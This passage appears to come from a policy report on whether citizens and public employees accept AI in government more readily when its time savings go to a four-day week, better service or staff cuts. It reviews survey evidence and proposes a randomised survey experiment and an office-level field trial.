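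Citizens could also ask for the gains as lower taxes. The Dutch government's planned saving of €3.5 billion a year would be worth about €190 per inhabitant if it were all passed on this way.

Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most Americans want any profits from AI to be shared broadly and equitably. A four-day week for public employees alone could therefore seem unfair, particularly if private employees were losing jobs to the same technology. Unions could reply that governments are large employers and that shorter hours might spread from them to other workplaces, but voters who work 40 hours a week would have no guarantee of that.

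The best evidence on resentment is the South Cambridgeshire residents' survey, in which about 45% supported the four-day week. That is substantial support, though short of a majority, and the policy had nothing to do with AI. Residents might be more supportive if AI made the shorter week possible than if staff achieved it by working harder, or they might think staff had done less to earn it.

The evidence suggests that citizens are more likely to accept AI if the gains go into better service, because accuracy, a right of appeal and quick replies all raise support or trust. It also suggests that openly linking AI to job losses reduces support somewhat. Almost nothing is known about whether shorter hours would raise or lower public support. Training and clear rules probably do more to get employees to use an AI assistant than giving them any share of the gains would. A share might matter more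 when managers need staff to help redesign their own jobs, but the surveys did not test this.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to compare how people accept the same AI system when the gain goes to shorter hours, better service or staff cuts. Researchers could run one with citizens fairly cheaply. They would describe a benefits office where AI saves a fifth of staff time without making more mistakes, and randomly assign each participant one of four endings:

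- Staff work a four-day week on full pay, and claimants wait ten weeks for a decision, as before.
- Staff keep their hours, and the wait falls to six weeks.
- The office employs a fifth fewer people, the wait stays at ten weeks, and the government saves the money.
- The description ends without saying what happens to the time.

Participants would then say whether they found the AI acceptable, whether they trusted the office and whether they would apply online. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two endings would take about 1,500 people per ending, or 6,000 in all. Detecting a nine-point gap, like the one in the Ipsos poll, would take only about 450 per ending. The researchers should also record participants' politics and working hours, to see whether people who work long hours resent the four-day week most. They could add a version in which the savings pay for nurses,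 since voters may judge a staff cut by where the money goes.

Surveys are less useful for studying employees, who may not act as they say they would when their own job is at stake. An agency with 60 local offices could instead introduce the same AI tool in all of them and randomly divide the offices into three groups. Twenty would be promised half of the time saved as time off, twenty would be told to use it to clear their backlog, and twenty would be told nothing. The agency would have to assign whole offices rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to one another, and it would have to keep its promises.

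After a year, the agency could compare how often staff in each group used the tool and how many tasks they suggested automating. It could also compare the time staff said they had saved with the savings shown in case records. If staff in the offices with no promise reported much smaller savings than the records showed, they were probably hiding part of the gain. A fourth group, with a promise of job cuts, would complete the comparison, but few unions would agree to it and few managers would want to announce it.
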